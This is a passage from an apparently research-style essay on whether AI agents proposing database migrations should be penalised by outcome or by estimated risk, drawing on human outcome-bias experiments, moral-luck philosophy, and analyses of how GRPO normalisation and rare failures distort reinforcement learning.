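Asking participants for an estimate before they read the ending made little difference, and the small improvement may have been chance. Their second estimate, made after they read the ending, still depended on what had happened. If a company asks an assessor for a new estimate after a migration, that estimate could also depend on the outcome.

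The expert's figure worked much better. It removed any clear difference in ratings of probability and negligence, although more than half of the participants still rated the probability above the 5 per cent they had just read. But it removed only about half of the effect on punishment. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a junction to test a repaired car, the expert's figure reduced the punishment gap only from 1.45 to 1.12. So even if everyone accepts the logged estimate, evaluators will probably still punish bad luck unless the penalty is set by multiplying the estimate by the harm.

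Kneer and Skoczeń had more success when they described both possible endings and then said which one had occurred. In the flood story, the punishment gap fell from 1.22 to 0.44, and the gaps in probability and negligence were no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining punishment gap was again larger in the junction story, at 0.91. A company could try this with little effort by adding to each incident report a short description of the same migration going well.

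#### Negligence as a rival explanation

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that many supposed effects of outcomes are really effects of perceived negligence. Most earlier experiments left out how careful the person had been, so participants assumed more carelessness when the outcome was worse.

In the first experiment by Nobes and colleagues, 300 people read about Peter Garmess, who comes home to an empty house, hears noises, arms himself and kills a man he glimpses in his daughter's bedroom. The dead man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess had never met. Participants assigned 2.00 points more punishment, on a scale from 0 to 10, when he had killed the boyfriend. Their ratings of his negligence accounted for 1.66 points of that difference, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable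 from zero. With perceived negligence held constant, participants blamed him slightly less for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar.

A man died in both versions, however, which limited the difference between the outcomes. A second experiment, with 241 people, compared the boyfriend's death with a burglar escaping unharmed. Perceived negligence still mattered greatly, but the outcome now had a strong effect of its own on punishment. Participants usually gave heavy punishments only when they thought Garmess was negligent and the outcome was bad. The difference between a lost database and a working one is closer to the contrast in this second experiment. Perceived negligence may therefore explain most of the extra blame that an unlucky proposer gets, but probably not all of the extra punishment.

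The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues hold that people first want to blame whoever caused the harm and then find negligence to justify it. Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that ratings collected together could fit either order, with blame first or negligence first. The flood experiment provides better evidence. Kneer and Skoczeń used the expert's estimate of 5 per cent to change what people believed about the probability, and blame and punishment then fell, so at least part of the influence must run from probability to blame.

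### Language models as judges

A language model that assesses proposals or reviews failures might have learned the same habits from human writing. The two biases need separate tests. To test for hindsight bias, someone could tell a model how a migration ended, ask how probable failure had been beforehand, and compare the answer with one from a session where the model wasn't told the result.

When failures are rare, even a small change in their estimated probability would matter. If the estimate for the slow plan increased from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, the risk penalty would rise from 2 to 22.

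A model could reconstruct the probability perfectly and still recommend a harsher penalty after a failure, as people did in the flood story. A test of this would give a model identical proposals with an agreed probability but different results, and ask it to set the penalty for each. No such test on proposals by AI agents appears to have been published, so it is too early to say whether model judges have outcome bias.

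A company doesn't have to wait for the answer, because it can control what a model reads far more easily than what a human evaluator hears. It can remove the result from the record before the model sees it. It can also submit the record in two separate sessions, once with the true result and once with the opposite one, and compare the penalties. If the model has all the information the proposer had and the penalties still differ, the difference measures the model's outcome bias on that case.

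### Moral luck

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator ought to treat the two agents alike. The usual justification is the control principle, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they can control. Immanuel Kant defended a version of it when he wrote that a good will keeps its full worth even if misfortune prevents it from achieving anything. Neither agent controlled whether its migration would be the one in a thousand that fails, so by this principle they deserve the same penalty.

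Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams showed in a pair of 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*, how hard it is to judge people without regard to luck. Nagel describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop, people blame him far more than if the road had stayed empty, although his negligence is the same. Nobes and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which a driver steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid some sticks, 3.1 per cent of participants wanted to send her to jail. When it hid two children, 79.8 per cent wanted to jail her for several months or more.

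Nagel sees a difficulty in excusing people for bad luck, because results are not the only thing outside their control. The negligent driver was also unlucky to live on a street with children, and perhaps to have been born with a careless temperament. Nagel argues that if we excuse everything that depends on luck, hardly anything is left to judge, and he doesn't offer a solution.

The two agents face the same regress. It was luck that one agent got a job involving a live database while another spent the day renaming files, and neither chose the training that gave it its policy. A company that applied the control principle consistently would never penalise any agent. But the company doesn't have to go that far, because it wants to change what the agent proposes next and can do that without settling what the agent deserves. A careless policy is worth correcting whoever is responsible for it.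 On that view, the two agents should get the same penalty because their policies produced the same proposal and need the same correction.

Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if the driver felt only the sorrow of a bystander, and Williams calls the additional feeling agent-regret. This may explain why people who cause harm without fault should apologise or help, but it isn't a reason for others to punish them, since they did nothing wrong. In the migration example, it could justify giving the unlucky agent the work of restoring the database, but not suspending its permissions. Even then, the main reason to give it that work is convenience, unless one thinks that an AI agent has something like regret.

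#### What people think when they compare the cases

Philosophers often assume that people will judge the lucky and the unlucky driver differently even when they consider them together. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this by giving 84 people both endings of the flood story, with a different farmer in each. Ignoring differences of up to five points on a 100-point scale, about four in five gave the two farmers the same probability of a flood, and about as many judged them equally negligent. More than 60 per cent blamed them equally, but only 49 per cent gave them the same punishment.

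Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people who see only the flood and judge the farmer more negligent are making a mistake by their own standards. They don't think punishing the unlucky farmer more is necessarily a mistake, because many people still do so when they see both cases, which they take to show that the ordinary idea of punishment includes the result. They add that people who see only the bad ending probably punish too much, since the effect on punishment was nearly twice as large when participants read one story as when they read both.

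The conclusion about blame seems right, but the one about punishment is a weaker guide to policy, since people can agree on a practice that serves no purpose. A manager who compares the two migrations side by side and still wants to penalise the unlucky agent more may only be expressing the company's anger. She has to say what the larger penalty would achieve in order to defend it.

#### Results as evidence of fault

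The simplest defence of punishing bad luck is that a bad result is evidence of how someone acted. In *Luck and Desert* (1986), the philosopher Norvin Richards argued that we may treat an unlucky driver more harshly because the accident makes us surer of how badly he was driving. On this view, his luck affects what we know about him without changing what he deserves.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. If all we know is that a space shuttle has exploded, they write, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. Results deserve more weight when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, and especially when the decision-maker has a motive to lie about them. Results can also show that a probability estimate was wrong, as a run of black cards would for a deck of unknown composition. Their experiments rule out these reasons for using the outcome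 by giving participants everything the decision-maker knew.

Whether this defence applies to the two agents depends on what "identical" covers. If the company knows that both agents did the same checks, the failure adds no information, and the unlucky agent should not get a larger penalty than the other. But if the company has only the text of the two proposals, the failure makes it more likely that the unlucky agent skipped its checks, and the informativeness principle supports a larger penalty. In that case the manager would be right to treat the agents differently, though she should look at the logs first, since they might show directly whether the checks were done.

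This defence does not justify what people did in the experiments. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, the principal could see exactly what her partner had bought. The two versions of the Garmess story described Garmess's conduct in the same words. Nobes and colleagues suggest that their participants may have reasonably revised their opinion of Garmess when they learned who had died, but it is hard to see what the victim's identity could add when they already knew what Garmess did.

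### Lewis's penal lottery

David Lewis found a defence of punishing results that doesn't treat them as evidence. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), he asks why the law punishes a murderer more than someone who tried just as hard to kill and missed. In Oregon, for example, the minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder, according to Brownback and Kuhn.

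Lewis imagines a state that punishes every attempted murder by making the offender draw a straw. A short straw means a severe punishment, and a long straw means a light one. The state sets the proportion of short straws to match the risk the offender imposed on the victim. Two people who made the same attempt then receive the same sentence, which is the draw, even if one ends up much worse off.

Lewis then changes the procedure. The state could replace the straw lottery with a re-enactment of the crime, in which the offender shoots at a dummy under the same conditions and receives the severe punishment if the shot would have killed. But the original shot was already a random trial with the right odds, so the state might as well use that. It would then punish completed murders severely and failed attempts lightly, much as existing law does. Anyone who accepts the lottery can therefore defend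 existing law on the same grounds. Those who find the lottery unjust have to explain why existing law is better. Lewis does not claim to have proved that the lottery is just.

An outcome penalty works the same way. Each agent that proposes the slow plan takes on a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 2,000 penalty, and each agent that proposes the fast plan takes on ten times that chance. Only the unlucky agents receive the penalty, but all those that proposed the same plan accepted the same gamble. Nobody has to calculate the odds, because they come from the migration itself. If Lewis is right, a manager who penalises only the unlucky agent can answer the complaint that she treats equals unequally, as long as the company announced the outcome penalty beforehand.

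Some people will object that fairness depends on what happens to each party in the end, so giving everyone an equal chance of a heavy penalty doesn't make it fair to those who receive it. This objection is serious when the penalty is 15 more years in prison, but weaker when it is a number subtracted from a reward during training, unless AI agents have interests that the subtraction can harm.

A more practical objection is that the lottery is unnecessary if someone can estimate the risk. The company could charge both agents 2. Lewis's state has the same option, since it must know the risk to prepare the straws. The lottery is most useful when nobody knows the odds and the original act can serve as the draw.

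Lewis's argument also doesn't excuse the manager who started with a risk penalty. Her company has already penalised each agent 2 for the chance of failure. In Lewis's scheme, the draw is the whole punishment, with no fixed fine for the same risk. If she penalises the unlucky agent another 2,000, and would do so after every such failure, agents that propose the slow plan receive an average penalty of 4 for an expected harm of 2. She would need some other reason for the extra penalty, such as evidence that the agent had skipped a check.

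## How much does one rare failure say about the proposal behind it?

In the migration example, the fast plan fails ten times as often as the slow one. Suppose an investigator finds a destroyed database but no record of which plan the agent used, and considers the two plans equally likely before taking the failure into account. The failure makes the fast plan ten times as likely as the slow one. A success is evidence for the slow plan, but it is so weak that it would take about 254 successes to offset one failure.

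A failure is weaker evidence about the plan when something else could have caused it. The faulty disk from the earlier example brings down 1 database in 200 under either plan. Including it raises the failure rates to 1.5 per cent for the fast plan and 0.6 per cent for the other, so a failure is only 2.5 times as likely under the fast plan. Mistakes by other agents would have the same effect.

The investigator in this example already knows both failure rates. A proposer that learns from outcome penalties has to estimate them from its own scores, which takes far more migrations.

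### Telling two plans apart by their scores

If an agent proposes the fast plan 50 times, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. In that case the plan's average score is 10, which is higher than the slow plan can ever score, even though the fast plan's true average is −10.

The number of migrations needed to see the difference follows from three steps.

1. Scores for the same plan vary only because of the harm. The standard deviation of one fast migration's score is 2,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 199, and for a slow one it is 2,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 63.
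2. After *n* migrations of each kind, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √((199² + 63²)/*n*) ≈ 209/√*n*.
3. The true difference is 14. It equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for a clear result, when √*n* = 2 × 209/14, so *n* is about 890.

After 890 migrations with each plan, the agent would expect about nine failures of the fast plan and one of the slow plan. It would still have only a 50% chance of a clear result, because the difference it observes will be smaller than the true one about half the time. It would need about 1,750 migrations with each plan for an 80% chance.

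An exact risk penalty distinguishes the plans after one proposal of each, since the fast one scores −10 and the slow one +4. If random errors typically changed each penalty by half its size, two or three proposals of each kind would still be enough to tell them apart. An assessor who always made the same mistake would be a bigger problem, because averaging does not remove it.

The outcome penalty gets worse as failures get rarer. If they were ten times rarer and did ten times the harm, the agent would need almost 9,000 migrations of each kind. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states the general problem that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that an agent fails less often than some rate ε. Its example is a car maker that thinks one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The maker would have to test the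 car for at least that many miles to know whether selling it was worthwhile.

### How the noise enters training

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language-model agents with reinforcement learning, collect a batch of attempts and compare each attempt's reward with the average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

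Suppose a batch contains 32 fast and 32 slow plans under an outcome penalty. About 70 per cent of such batches contain no failure. In those batches the average reward is 8, so each fast plan has an advantage of +2 and each slow plan −2, and the agent becomes more likely to propose the fast plan.

If one fast plan fails, the average reward falls to about −23. The failed attempt has an advantage of about −1,967, while every other attempt is above average. The advantages of the fast plans add up to −936, against +64 in a batch with no failure, so training on this batch discourages fast plans about fifteen times as strongly as training on a failure-free batch encourages them. If the failed plan is a slow one, the total for the fast plans is +1,064, and training wrongly gives fast plans strong encouragement.

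The total for the fast plans averages −224 over all possible batches, so the method is right in the long run. But the agent moves towards the fast plan most of the time, and only rare, very large corrections bring it back. Such a correction may also overshoot and leave the agent too cautious. Larger batches help, but a batch needs about 540 proposals before the chance that it contains no failures falls below 5 per cent. Smaller steps also help, but they slow learning.

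Limiting the size of each update would do harm here. If the trainer capped each batch's update at 64 in either direction, the corrections would shrink to the size of the ordinary updates, which would outweigh them because they are more numerous.

### Group normalisation

Many language models now learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, the advantage of each attempt is:

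(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The division keeps updates to a similar size across tasks, but it removes most of the information about how much harm a failure did. The figures below are calculations from the formula, not measurements of trained agents.

If one of eight fast plans fails, seven rewards are 10 and one is −1,990, so the average is −240 and the standard deviation is about 661. The failed attempt's normalised reward is −1,750/661 ≈ −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. If the harm were 2 million, the standard deviation would grow in proportion to the failed attempt's distance from the average, so its normalised reward would still be −2.65. A plan worth 9 among seven plans worth 10 would also get −2.65.

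*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the opposite case, a single attempt with an unusually high reward. In a group of *G* attempts, a lone outlier's advantage is √(*G* − 1) however far its reward is from the others, or √7 ≈ 2.65 for eight attempts. Some programs compute the standard deviation slightly differently, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 for the same case.

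The agent also learns little from failures when all eight proposals in a group use the same fast plan. About 92 per cent of such groups contain no failure, so all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. When one plan does fail, the agent learns to avoid whatever distinguished that proposal from the other seven, which may be only its wording.

#### When the update favours the worse plan

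Groups that contain both plans have a more serious problem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the smallest possible group, with one fast and one slow plan, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in rewards. The fast plan gets +1 whenever it succeeds, which is in 99 per cent of the comparisons, and the size of its rare loss has no effect.

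Four fast and four slow plans give almost the same result. The table shows the fast plans' average advantage, first with only the group's average subtracted and then with the division as well. The slow plans' average advantage is the same size with the opposite sign.

| Result in the group | Probability | Average subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 95.7% | +2 | +1.00 |
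| One fast plan fails | 3.9% | −248 | −0.38 |
| One slow plan fails | 0.4% | +252 | +0.38 |
| Average over all groups | | −7 | +0.94 |

The last row includes the rare groups with two or more failures. The average update is correctly against the fast plan without the division, but favours it with the division, although that plan is worse by 14 in expectation. More training doesn't help, because the average update has the wrong sign. With the division, the fast plan would have to fail about one time in four before the average update turned against it.

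*SocialRL* (2026) derives that the distortion in GRPO shrinks in proportion to 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size, so very large groups recover the true direction of improvement. But with failures as rare as these, a group of 400, half fast and half slow, would still favour the fast plan on average, and a group of 600 would only slightly favour the slow plan. Bay and Yearick describe 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes.

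They also calculate how large a group must be when rewards are simply right or wrong. If one of the two results has a 5 per cent chance, a group of 69 gives 95 per cent of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a group of eight gives only about half. Their approximate formula gives group sizes of about 250 for a 1 per cent chance and 2,500 for a 1 in 1,000 chance, but it underestimates the size needed for rare results.

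#### Clipped rewards

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This works like the cap on penalties discussed earlier. If the range is −10 to +10, a failed migration scores only −10, and the agent learns to prefer the fast plan. The lower limit would have to be below about −434 to keep the plans ranked correctly.

Tian and colleagues pass rewards through a function that keeps them in a fixed range. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which trains a system to run a ride-hailing service, squashes group-normalised rewards into the range −1 to +1 to limit extreme values. The failed migration's −2.65 would become −0.99. But the paper uses the squashed values only in an added component and keeps the original rewards for the main calculation.

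A trainer who needs a fixed range can divide every reward by the same number before applying any limit. Dividing by 200 turns a failure into about −10 and the two successes into 0.05 and 0.03, which keeps the plans in the same order. However, when neither plan fails, their rewards differ by only 0.02, so the agent will learn slowly from that difference.

In papers on GRPO, "clipping" usually means limiting how far one update can change the probability of an action, which is different from the clipping discussed here. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) varied that limit and found that it didn't bias the results.

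### Evidence that the division distorts learning

Bereket and Leskovec also provide the closest experimental evidence for the problem in the table. They trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event, and rewarded them according to the probability they had given to the actual result. In a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category had its own true probability, and a very simple model had to choose a number from 1 to 99 per cent. With GRPO, the model ended up giving 1 per cent whenever the true probability was below half and 99 per cent whenever it was above. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed.

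They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

The cause is similar to that in the migration example. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, confident predictions all do well and their rewards are close together, so the division enlarges the differences between them. When it does happen, the most confident predictions do very badly, the rewards spread out, and the division shrinks the penalty. This matters for risk penalties too, because a company might train its assessor this way. If the assessor behaved like the model in the simulation, it would give a 1 per cent risk to a plan that failed 40 per cent of the time.

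Several later papers have dropped the division for related reasons. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains an agent to forecast events, still subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives some results more weight than others. *Cord* (2026) does the same after showing that the division gives a lone minority result in a group of *K* a weight of about √*K*. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division can give rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. It instead multiplies all advantages by a fixed factor of 6, and in one comparison this version learned faster and reached a higher peak.

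There are also arguments for keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it acts as a step size that adapts to each task. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, the model got the format right 76 per cent of the time with ordinary GRPO and never without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. It also reports that the division makes little difference in mathematics, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

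Migration rewards are unreliable in this sense because the same plan can earn +10 or −1,990, so there is a strong case for dropping the division under an outcome penalty. But dropping it brings back the large, rare corrections that the division had hidden, as with the −248 in the table. A fixed divisor would bring the corrections down to a manageable size without changing their average direction, but the trainer would still need many failures to estimate that direction reliably.

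Other adjustments help less. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves differences between groups in the same batch. But a batch with no failure would still have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it would magnify the preference for the fast plan. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. It would keep a failure-free group of four fast and four slow plans, because their rewards of 10 and 6 differ. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that keeping only mixed groups introduces a bias, which dividing by the standard deviation rescales but does not remove.

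Methods that use only the ranking of attempts also ignore how bad a failure was. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) trains on the best few attempts in each sample. It derives that this leans towards risk by a limited amount, whereas subtracting the group's average does not lean towards risk.

Under a risk penalty, none of this changes which plan scores higher. The four fast plans score −10 each and the four slow ones +4, so after normalisation every fast plan gets −1 and every slow plan +1. GRPO then pushes the agent towards the slow plan in every group.

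### Making failures less rare

A company that wants to learn from results can produce more failures than would occur naturally. The usual method is importance sampling, in which the company tests the agent more often in conditions where failure is likely, then reweights the results to correct for this.

Suppose 1 database in 50 has hidden links to live systems. The fast plan fails on half of those and never on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100.

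1. It draws linked databases for half of its tests, when they would naturally make up 2 per cent. One test in four now ends in failure.
2. It gives each result a weight equal to the natural frequency of that kind of database divided by its frequency in the tests. For linked databases this is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.
3. It adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of tests. On average this gives 1/4 × 0.04 = 0.01, which is the true failure rate.

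The company needs about 33 times fewer tests than with random sampling to get the same precision. It can use the same weights in training, but it must apply them to successes as well as failures. It should not multiply rewards by the weights before group normalisation, because the division in that step would remove any weight shared by the whole group, just as it removes the size of the harm.

The method depends on knowing where failures are likely. If the company never tests a kind of database on which the plan fails, its estimate will be too low. If it tests that kind very rarely, a single failure there gets a very large weight and the estimate becomes erratic again. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) notes that in complicated settings, such as large financial portfolios, nobody may know which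 conditions to make more common.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Davar and colleagues use extreme value theory instead, a branch of statistics that estimates very large losses from moderately large ones. They want an agent to minimise its average loss in the worst 0.2 per cent of cases. In a sample of 2,000 runs, only four fall into that group, so one unusually bad run can greatly change the average.

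Their method works in four steps. It first picks a threshold that marks the start of the large losses, and then records by how much each larger loss exceeds it. It fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to these excesses. The curve has a scale σ, which describes how large the excesses typically are, and a shape ξ, which describes how slowly very large ones become rare. The average loss in the worst cases is then approximately:

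*u* + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (*s*^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Here *u* is the threshold, and *s* is the share of runs above it divided by the share counted as worst cases. Suppose 5 per cent of migrations cause an outage of more than 60 minutes, and the fitted curve has σ = 30 and ξ = 0.5. For the worst 0.2 per cent, *s* is 25, and the formula gives an average outage of 600 minutes. The company can estimate this even if it has hardly ever seen an outage that long.

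Davar and colleagues use a statistical test to choose a threshold between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the losses. In a sample of 2,000, this would leave between 40 and 420 observations, compared with four for the plain average. Their method came closer to the best policy than the plain average did in simulations and in a test on hedging a financial option, though neither method quite reached it in the hedging test. Its advantage was greater when extreme losses were larger and when there were fewer samples. The technique also needs a separate set of runs for each parameter in the policy, so it suits policies with a handful of parameters but not a language model with billions.

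In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to a neural network that predicts the range of possible future rewards for each action. The network learns ordinary results from samples as usual and uses a fitted Pareto curve for extreme ones. They argue that this makes its estimates of extreme losses less erratic, and report that the method did better than other risk-averse methods on various tasks.

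This approach would not work for the migration example, because a migration there does either no harm or 2,000 units of harm. It would be useful if the company recorded smaller problems, such as brief outages or a few lost records. Even then, the extrapolation assumes that disasters are larger versions of the small problems. Deleting a database is probably a different kind of failure from a long outage, so records of short outages might be little help in estimating how often it happens.

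### Learning from weaker agents' failures

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to use other agents' past failures to test a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training attempts, it fell once in about 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have taken longer than training to reach a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall.

Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often than the finished one. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records of those versions to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To search for failures, they repeatedly drew a set of random starting positions and ran the finished agent from the one the network rated most dangerous, until the agent failed. To estimate how often it failed overall, they used the network to decide which positions to test more often, then applied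 importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

They also tested an agent that drove a simulated car. The table gives the number of attempts each method needed. The first two rows give the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash in the driving simulator | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall by the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
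| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows were within that range 95 per cent of the time. In another test, Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing gave no way to choose among 36 of them, because those 36 never failed. The agent chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked.

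The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to those of strong ones. Restarting from positions where earlier versions had failed often revealed failures quickly, but one humanoid agent had learned to cope with all of those positions and still failed elsewhere. A predictor could miss new kinds of failure for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and relying on them if they reveal several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

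In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used learned predictions of failure while training a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. Several neural networks predicted the range of results for each action, and the car learned to choose actions whose worst predicted results were not too bad. Its speed limit rose only as the networks predicted with more confidence that going faster was safe. Compared with ordinary training, the car had fewer than half as many failures and ended up more than 10 per cent faster. The predictions could steer it away from a dangerous manoeuvre before it had crashed often enough to lower that manoeuvre's average reward.

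### From failures to a risk penalty

A risk penalty needs an estimate of how likely a proposal is to fail, and a model trained on past results can provide one. A company could collect old migration proposals, including many from weaker agents, along with their results, and train a model to predict the probability of failure from the proposal and the state of the database. It could then base the penalty for each new proposal on that prediction. A failure in the training data would raise the penalty for every similar proposal, including those that go well, whereas an outcome penalty affects only the agent whose proposal happened to fail.

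The company would have to correct the predictor's numbers first. Uesato and colleagues needed it mainly to rank situations by danger, and they note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. This did little harm in their tests because the importance weights corrected for it, but it would matter a great deal in a risk penalty. If the predictor overestimated every risk fivefold, the penalties would be 100 for the fast plan and 10 for the slow one. The slow plan would then score 6 − 10 = −4, and the agent would do best to propose nothing.

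To correct this, the company can use the predictor to choose its tests, then estimate the true failure rate with importance sampling. If the average predicted failure rate is 5 per cent and the estimate from the tests is 1 per cent, the company can divide every prediction by five. This makes the penalties right on average, though some kinds of proposal may still be penalised too heavily and others too lightly. The company also has to keep recording results after it stops penalising agents for them, since a new agent may fail in ways that older ones never did.

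## What attitude to risk does each penalty teach?

A proposer that learns from penalties also learns how much chance of harm to accept for a given gain (its risk appetite). A risk-neutral learner with unlimited experience would end up with the same appetite under either penalty. When experience is limited, an outcome penalty makes many learners too bold and some too cautious, while a risk penalty teaches them the assessor's attitude to risk.

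### Before and after the first failure

A simple learner might keep proposing a plan until the plan's average score falls below zero, then drop it for good. Under an outcome penalty, the slow plan scores +6 when it works and −1,994 when it fails.

1. If the first failure comes on run *n*, the total score at that point is 6*n* − 2,000.
2. This is below zero if *n* is 333 or less.
3. The chance that the first failure comes within 333 runs is 1 − 0.999³³³ ≈ 0.28.

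The learner therefore abandons the slow plan at its first failure about 28 per cent of the time, although the plan is worth +4 a run on average. Later failures can also push the learner's running average below zero, which raises the chance of ever dropping the plan to about a third. Insurance mathematics gives a similar figure, because an insurer with no starting reserves goes bankrupt with a probability close to its expected claims divided by its premiums, which here is 2/6.

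The fast plan scores +10 until its first failure, so the same learner has no reason to drop it before then. The table shows two large groups of these learners, one starting with the fast plan and the other with the slow plan.

| Runs completed | Still proposing the fast plan | Have dropped the slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 13.5% | 18.1% |

Boldness fades with experience because a learner that keeps using the fast plan eventually sees it fail. But excessive caution grows, because a learner that has dropped the slow plan gets no more evidence about it. Suppose the slow plan fails on run 100, leaving a total of −1,400, and the learner drops it. If the learner had kept using the plan, there would have been a 79 per cent chance that the next 234 runs all succeeded, which would have brought the average back above zero.

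Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. They simulated learners that chose between a certain option and a risky one and increasingly favoured whichever had given good returns. The learners came to avoid the risky option even when both had the same average return. They tried it again after good luck and found it less good than it had seemed, but stopped trying it after bad luck. Slower learning reduced the effect. Both migration plans carry some risk, so the equivalent of the certain option is to propose nothing.

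A company can reduce the effect by pooling its agents' experience. If a hundred agents each ran the slow plan 50 times and combined their scores before judging it, their average would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling below zero. The company could also make agents retry plans they have dropped, but it would lose 10 on average each time an agent retried the fast plan. An operator who permanently bars an agent from migrating databases after one failure makes the same mistake as the simple learner.

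When reinforcement learning penalises a plan, it usually makes the plan less likely rather than ruling it out. The plan then appears in fewer batches, so the agent gathers evidence about it more slowly, and a large correction after one unlucky failure can take a long time to undo.

### How people respond to rare losses

People who learn about a risk from experience often behave as if rare events were less likely than they are. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among people who read these odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss. Among others, who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons that showed one random result per press, only 28 per cent did.

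Small samples explain much of the difference. The participants typically stopped after about 15 presses in total. Someone who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. The fast plan has a 1 in 100 chance of failure, so someone who tried it seven times would have a 93 per cent chance of never seeing it fail.

A language-model agent can learn about a risk from its instructions, which might state that the fast plan fails 1 time in 100, or from its training rewards. The human results are a reason to test both, because an agent that handles stated odds sensibly may still have learned from its rewards to take more risks.

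Hertwig's participants were too willing to gamble, while Denrell and March's learners were too cautious. The two findings are compatible because the hot stove effect occurs only after a bad experience, and when losses are rare, most people don't encounter one. Hertwig's participants could also try both buttons freely before making a choice that counted, so they could keep exploring after an early loss.

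Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) compared frequent small penalties with rare large ones in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment in reducing violation behaviors*. Across four studies, 816 participants repeatedly had the chance to gain by breaking a rule. Some faced frequent inspections with small fines, and others faced rare inspections with large fines. The expected cost of breaking the rule was the same for both groups. The frequent small fines prevented more violations, even when the researchers announced the size of the fine beforehand. This advantage was larger when the rare inspections were even less frequent, and it disappeared when inspections were moderately common.

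The risk penalty is likewise frequent and small, while the outcome penalty is rare and large. If AI agents responded as these people did, the risk penalty would deter them more. The study is not a direct test, though, because its rare fines followed inspections, not accidents. It is also a reason to be cautious about assessing only a random sample of proposals to save money, because that replaces small, regular penalties with larger, rarer ones.

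### When the worse choice earns more bonuses

In the cases above, the penalties were correct on average, but the learner had too little experience. An evaluator with outcome bias can create a different problem by rewarding the agent more, on average, for the worse choice.

In an experiment reported in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024), agents chose between two lotteries on behalf of a principal, who then decided whether to give them a bonus. One lottery dominated the other, meaning that for any sum of money it was at least as likely to pay that much or more. But on a given draw, the dominated lottery was more likely to pay the larger amount. The design of a follow-up, *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025), includes an example of how this can happen, with three equally likely draws.

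| Draw | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.80 | £0.10 |
| 2 | £9.80 | £20.00 |
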